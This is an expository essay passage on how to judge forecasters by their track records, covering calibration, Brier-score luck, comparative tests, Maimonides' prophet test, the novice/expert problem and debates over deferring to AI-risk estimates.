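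*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) explains why a suitable way of randomising must exist. Suppose the opponent had to reveal their plan first, including the probabilities behind any random choices. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed set of probabilities, and be nearly calibrated. Under the minimax theorem for two-player games, a player who can do well against every plan the opponent might reveal also has a randomised plan that does just as well without seeing the opponent's. The forecaster can therefore be nearly calibrated without knowing the opponent's plan or any meteorology.

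Few newspaper columnists are likely to use this method, which needs a long run of forecasts to work. But the result means that good calibration doesn't prove expertise, even over an unlimited record. A cleverer test of a single forecaster may not help either. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni showing that if a test finishes in a fixed time and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it too.

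### Answering the same questions

A second forecaster makes ignorance much easier to detect. The days on which one person forecast a 50% chance of rain can be sorted by what a rival forecast. If it rained every time the rival said 100% and never when the rival said 0%, the first person was missing something that could be known. In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, assuming that one of them is. Foster and Vohra warn that if both are ignorant, both may be able to pass a test meant to find someone who knows the truth. The forecasters also have to commit to their predictions before seeing each other's, or the ignorant one can copy.

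Having forecasters answer the same questions also removes much of the luck from comparing them. On sets of 100 questions with a mix like the one Aldous used, with true chances from 5% to 95%, a perfect forecaster's average Brier score typically varies by about 0.018 from one set to another. Being 10 percentage points off on every question worsens the score by only 0.01 on average. Telling a perfect forecaster from one who is 10 points off, at the usual standard, takes about 5,900 questions each if they answer different questions from this mix, but only about 530 if they answer the same ones, because a surprising result worsens both their scores.

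*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a quick way to check whether luck could explain a result. If two people's probabilities typically differ by $\delta$, luck typically moves the gap between their average Brier scores by at most about $\delta/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ shared questions. For a typical difference of 10 points and 100 questions, that is 0.01, so a gap below 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's contest for the 2010 football World Cup with rough estimates, beating the head of department, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. He concludes that he probably got lucky.

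A study of a similar contest, *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020), simulated the tournament's 64 matches assuming that the winning contestant's probabilities were exactly right. Even then, that contestant won only 28% of the time. Winning 95% of the time would have taken about 576 matches, or nine World Cups of that size.

Showing that a forecaster can beat a good prediction market takes even more predictions, because there is less room for improvement. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's takes about 350 independent questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. They assume that the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points and that the events have close to even odds. In their simulation, three artificial forecasters with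 better information than the market were slightly ahead after 350 questions, but none by a statistically significant amount.

Real comparisons usually use far fewer questions. At the end of 2024, Metaculus compared AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters who answered 122 questions. The professionals did better, but a lead that large would arise by luck about 8% of the time between equally good teams. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a comparison between an AI forecaster and prediction markets on 64 questions, which the system's developers said were too few to tell which was better. The seasonal Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions. In a simulation for Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, someone whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect forecaster in about 24% of fifty-question contests.

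A reader of that simulation asked whether a difference too small to show up in 100 questions matters. The reply was that being consistently off by 10 points does matter, and it could for someone deciding whether to pay for a flood barrier. But someone who can't tell which of two forecasters is better can average their forecasts. MacKay notes that the average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasts do on average. If one person says 60% and another says 80%, their Brier scores average 0.10 if the event happens and 0.50 if it doesn't. The average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09 or 0.49.

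## What a past record says about the next claim

A reader with a complete and fairly graded record still has to decide how much to trust the forecaster's next prediction. Some people stop listening after a single failure, some trust forecasters in proportion to their results, some forgive an original thinker almost any number of mistakes, and some think only the argument matters.

### One failure disqualifies

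Deuteronomy 18:21–22 sets a test for people who claim to speak for God. If what a prophet proclaims in God's name "does not take place or come true", the message did not come from God (translation quoted in The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Testing Prophecy*). In the twelfth century, the philosopher Maimonides turned this test into a procedure (English translation in Fordham University's *Yesodei HaTorah*). People ask the would-be prophet to predict the future many times, not to split the sea, and a mistake in even a small matter shows that he is a false prophet. Maimonides knew that diviners are sometimes right, and compared their words to chaff with some wheat mixed in.

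The reasoning is valid:

1. God is never wrong about what will happen.
2. A true prophet passes on only what God has said.
3. This man's prophecy failed.
4. So he is not a true prophet.

The rule works because its opening premise rules out any error. If the premise were about a competent economist instead of God, it would be false. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one miss in ten predictions, and a better than 99% chance in fifty. Applied to ordinary forecasters, the rule would eliminate nearly everyone except those who rarely make definite predictions. It is still a good rule for judging someone selling a trading system that "never loses", since one loss refutes that claim, though it wouldn't refute a claim that the system usually wins.

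Passing the test takes longer than failing it. According to the notes in *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, three correct predictions are enough under a later commentary, but Maimonides seems to have wanted more. Requiring more is wise, because one guesser in eight will get three even-odds questions right. The notes also include a story from the Jerusalem Talmud about an attempt to rig the result. Jeremiah had prophesied that his rival Hananiah would die before the end of the year. Hananiah died on its last day, but he had told his sons to hide his death for a day so that Jeremiah would seem to have been wrong.

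Maimonides makes an exception for prophecies of doom. God may relent if people repent, as the people of Nineveh did after Jonah's warning, so a war or famine that never comes doesn't discredit the prophet, but an unfulfilled promise of good things does. According to the notes, if God could withdraw a public promise, a false prophet could always say that the people hadn't deserved it, and there would be no way to test him.

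Under the exception, someone who predicts only disasters can never fail. The notes nevertheless treat a disaster that arrives as a clear sign of a true prophet. This is inconsistent, because if forecasters of doom gain trust when they are right, they have to lose some when they are wrong. Suppose that disasters foretold by true prophets arrive 60% of the time, because some people repent, and that those foretold by impostors arrive 10% of the time. A disaster that arrives then favours the prophet by 6 to 1, while one that fails to arrive favours the impostor by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1.

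### Trust in proportion to the record

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Past results may be the best evidence available, but a novice who can't answer the experts' questions apparently can't grade their old answers either.

Goldman's solution is that a claim can be out of a novice's reach at one time and easy to check at another. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will know. A person who keeps getting such claims right must have some way of knowing that the novice lacks, even if the novice has no idea what it is. Luck is an especially poor explanation when a question has thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient. Goldman adds that if proven experts train or recommend other people, those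 people probably deserve some trust too. (Maimonides has a similar rule. Moses vouched for Joshua, so nobody needed to test Joshua.)

A simple calculation shows how far a record should move a novice. Suppose commentators on some subject are right 60% of the time on average, and their true hit rates typically differ from that by 10 percentage points. For someone with $h$ hits in $n$ predictions, a good estimate of the chance that the next one comes true is

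$$\frac{h + 23 \times 0.60}{n + 23}$$

This amounts to giving everyone 23 imaginary predictions at the average hit rate before counting the real ones. (The 23 is $0.6 \times 0.4/0.1^2 - 1$, so it would be smaller if commentators differed more.)

| Record | Estimated chance that the next prediction comes true |
|---|---|
| No record | 60% |
| 9 hits in 10 | 69% |
| 3 hits in 10 | 51% |
| 90 hits in 100 | 84% |
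| 30 hits in 100 | 36% |

Ten predictions should therefore change a reader's mind only a little, however good or bad they look. The estimates assume that the predictions were independent, that nobody picked them for their outcomes, and that the next one is about as hard as the others.

Goldman admits that novices can seldom get hold of a record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) raises the more serious objection that in long-running disputes the two sides also disagree about what counts as success. Judging the advice to lock down during the Covid pandemic means weighing the deaths that lockdowns prevented against the economic and psychological harm they caused. Experts can't even agree on how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra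 cancer deaths to it, while other evidence suggests that death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy argues that where a record is easy to read, people will usually have read it already and settled the dispute.

Simon and Ehrlich could not agree on a rematch, which supports Levy's argument. But he assumes too quickly that people have already used the readable records. Kurzweil's book had been in print for more than a decade before Armstrong's volunteers graded its predictions for 2009.

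Experts can also shape their records to win a novice's trust. *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building* (Fan, 2026) uses mathematical models to argue that records help novices, but that an expert can still influence a novice who sees the whole record. Suppose 30% of experts are competent, and a novice will trust anyone who is at least 50% likely to be competent. If experts take a test that all the competent ones and none of the others pass, the novice will trust 30% of experts. If they choose an easier test that 43% of the others also pass, half of those who pass are competent, so the novice will trust everyone who passes, or 60% of experts. The novice has made no mistake, and asking for more information about the results wouldn't help. Fan argues that only institutional rules can solve the problem. One such rule is to have someone else set the questions, as forecasting tournaments do.

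Records can also do harm if the experts themselves rely on them. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, interprets the result with more or less skill and predicts the next toss. Everyone's record is scored correctly and visible to all. In one version the scientists form their beliefs from their own tosses alone, and in the other they also borrow, to varying degrees, the average opinion of those with the best records. Borrowing made the community less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because the scientists settled too early on the opinions of a few people.

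Estimating a coin's bias is far simpler than most scientific work. The harm in this model also came from experts copying one another, and an outsider who only reads their records doesn't cause that. But the outsider should be less impressed by agreement among ten experts if all ten have been following the same two.

### Valuing original thinkers for their best ideas

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), Scott Alexander imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half the hypotheses are false and half are as good as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and Alexander guesses that it still would be if only 1% were true, because people could test them all and throw away the failures. He thinks we should treat original thinkers the same way. For example, physicists accepted Isaac Newton's work on gravity and ignored his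 search for hidden codes in the Bible. The sensitivity to patterns that helped him understand gravity may also have made him see patterns that weren't there.

The argument needs three premises: good new ideas are rare, checking an idea is much easier than having it, and a bad idea does little harm before somebody rejects it. Alexander adds two sensible limits. If a person's first 99 ideas were stupid, the hundredth probably has a flaw even if it looks good. He also advises readers who don't trust themselves to spot mistakes to read somebody more conventional.

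The best objection is to the premise about harm, and it came from a commenter who used to make Alexander's argument and regretted it. The commenter argued that a persuasive person who misleads people can disrupt their thinking for years, and that a group that shares warnings will detect this more reliably than each listener alone. Communities also need a way to decide which claims others can safely build on. The commenter still wouldn't exclude an honest thinker for having mistaken ideas. Alexander mostly agreed, and said he had been thinking more of books than of meeting people. He also saw no way to aim the advice only at readers who can reject falsehoods.

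A commenter on Garfinkel's critical post defended Yudkowsky in a similar way, arguing that most people without a mixed record haven't made any big claims, and that for those who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but replied that this is a separate question from whether his *credences*, the probabilities he gives to things, deserve unusual weight. It matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%, and we can't work out which it is from someone's talent for new ideas.

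This distinction also limits Alexander's analogy. Physicists could test Newton's theory before relying on it, but nobody can test a 99% chance of extinction in advance, so anyone who adopts that number is simply trusting the person who gave it.

The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted to correct for this and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. The commenter thought it would rarely matter to a grantmaker whether a claim was 90% or 45% likely. Another participant replied that preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is worthwhile only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If AI is 99.99% certain to do so, the work keeps one ten-thousandth of its value, and if the chance is 50%, it keeps half. Roughly halving the probability that AI kills everyone therefore makes the work 5,000 times as valuable.

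The commenter thought it was a mistake to adopt one of a person's estimates without considering their related beliefs. Someone who is nearly certain of doom may also believe that money can do little about AI, which affects the decision too. This is a fair point, but to correct a whole worldview for overconfidence, we need some idea of how overconfident the person holding it is, and their past record is the obvious place to look.

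The commenter also had a good argument against relying on calibration alone. A person who repeats the consensus will often be well calibrated without contributing anything. If everyone defers to people like that, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and people with new ideas lose influence.

### Judging the argument and ignoring the person

An argument is equally sound whoever makes it. Someone who has checked all its facts and steps learns nothing more from the author's past mistakes, because a track record is only indirect evidence of whether the argument is sound. For example, a few lines of algebra are enough to answer Dorling's complaint about Ehrlich's $I = PAT$ formula, without considering either man's forecasting record.

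Few forecasts are that easy to check. An argument that a bank will fail depends on facts about its loans that most readers have to take from somebody else. The author may also have left out something important, which is harder to notice. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored ones. A reader who judged one company's study purely on its arguments would probably miss this pattern.

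Levy points out that skill in argument is different from knowledge. A well-prepared debater will usually seem more convincing to a lay audience than an expert, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Readers who "just look at the arguments" may therefore be judging the author's fluency.

Forecasters' written reasons contain useful evidence. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that, in one tournament, a language model's ratings of forecasters' explanations predicted accuracy better than human ratings did. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have memorized how some questions turned out. If the result holds up, it suggests that human readers miss some of the evidence in explanations.

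A reader can reasonably ignore who is making an argument if they can check its main facts, follow its steps and notice what is missing. They can test whether they would notice what is missing by reading an informed opponent. If the opponent's main objection surprises them, they were relying on trust. Arguments also seldom settle the exact probability. Two economists can accept the same arguments about a recession, yet one says 20% and the other 60%. Their calibration on earlier questions is then relevant even to a reader who understood everything they wrote.

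### How well forecasting skill lasts

A record is useful only if people who were accurate before tend to be accurate again. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied 326 volunteers who forecast 188 questions. They compared each person's accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve with their accuracy on the other 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they measured accuracy. So someone who did better than 84% of the group in the first half could expect to do better than about 65% of it in the second.

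That is a large drop, but luck explains some of it, because even 94 questions measure skill only roughly. Past results were still more informative than anything else the researchers had. Intelligence tests, thinking style, political knowledge and personal background together explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. In a related analysis that added results from 80 questions, the figure was 34% using a simple average of past accuracy and 57% using a model that adjusted for each question's difficulty and timing. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also describe past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy.

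*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) reports that the gap between the best and worst 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, persisted from year to year. This is weaker evidence because the ranking seems to have used forecasts from those same years, which would guarantee part of the gap.

All these people answered clear questions that somebody else had chosen. A columnist's record is probably a worse guide to future accuracy, because columnists choose their own subjects and word their predictions vaguely.

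### New subjects and longer time spans

If skill in one subject correlates with skill in another at 0.5, roughly half of a forecaster's advantage carries over. The commentator with 90 hits in 100 had an 84% chance of being right in the next prediction on the same subject, but would have only about a 72% chance on the new one.

Some forecasting skill seems to be general. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events. The test measures abilities such as paying attention to how often things usually happen. It also includes real forecasting questions, so it is partly a short track record. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile.

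People who know a subject well don't necessarily forecast it well. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers predicted whether other laboratories would get the same results as published cancer studies. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.61 on studies in their own area and 0.52 on the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but the study found no sign that expertise helped, and researchers were more optimistic about work in their own area. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about Covid-19, mentions a group of practised amateurs who appear to have beaten experts in infectious disease modelling on several questions.

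The superforecasters earned their name on questions about geopolitics. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they were the most successful 2% of the project's thousands of volunteers, and the questions looked months to a year ahead. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about other matters, over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. They include these:

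| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | gave it 2.3% | gave it 8.6% |
| Results on four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad | gave them 9.7% on average | gave them 24.6% on average |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kg in 2024 | expected $4.50 | expected $3.50 |
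| Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024 | expected 0.32 million | expected 0.60 million |

Superforecasters and experts were both too cautious about AI and too hopeful about green technology. The superforecasters expected less change in every row, which made them worse on AI and better on the climate questions. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting little change is useful in geopolitics over a few months, and it probably helped some superforecasters earn their reputation. Someone who relied on that reputation in a fast-changing field would have been badly misled.

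In the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between how accurate people had been so far and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right. But a reader who listened only to the most accurate participants would hear much the same range of views about the risks.

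### Youthful predictions, admitted errors and new methods

Forecasters also change their methods, and how much their earlier record counts depends on whether the change is real. Suppose a forecaster got 30 predictions right out of 100, adopted a new method and then got 8 right out of 10. If the new method is really different, only the last ten predictions count, and the formula above gives the next one a 66% chance of being right. If only the name has changed, all 110 count and the chance is 39%.

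Yudkowsky's 1999 guess about nanotechnology is weak evidence about him now if he has since learned to reason differently, and stronger evidence if he hasn't. His youth at the time doesn't settle which is true. Forecasters who disown their early work should also give up credit for its successes, so that their record doesn't count only the hits.

Admitting an error is better than denying it, but it is easy once everyone has seen the prediction fail. An admission counts for more if the forecaster identifies the faulty step in the reasoning and avoids it in later forecasts. Fisher came close to doing this with his later theory of debt. Ehrlich, however, hardly revised his views, so there is little reason to give his failures less weight because they are old.

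### Comparing the alternatives

A poor record is a reason to listen to someone else only if that person is likely to do better. To show that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no special deference, Garfinkel would have needed the records of other people who have thought about AI risk, but his post covered only Yudkowsky's. Someone with no record also shouldn't be treated as having a clean one. In the example with the formula, the commentator who had never made a prediction got 60%, which is better than someone with 3 hits in 10 but worse than someone with 9 hits in 10.

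Readers who stop trusting an expert often rely on their own judgement instead, which also has a track record. In the 2022 tournament, a comparison group of educated members of the public did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. Extending the current trend also did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. A reader who is disappointed with one expert will therefore usually do better to take the median of several experts' forecasts, or to extend the trend, than to guess for themselves.
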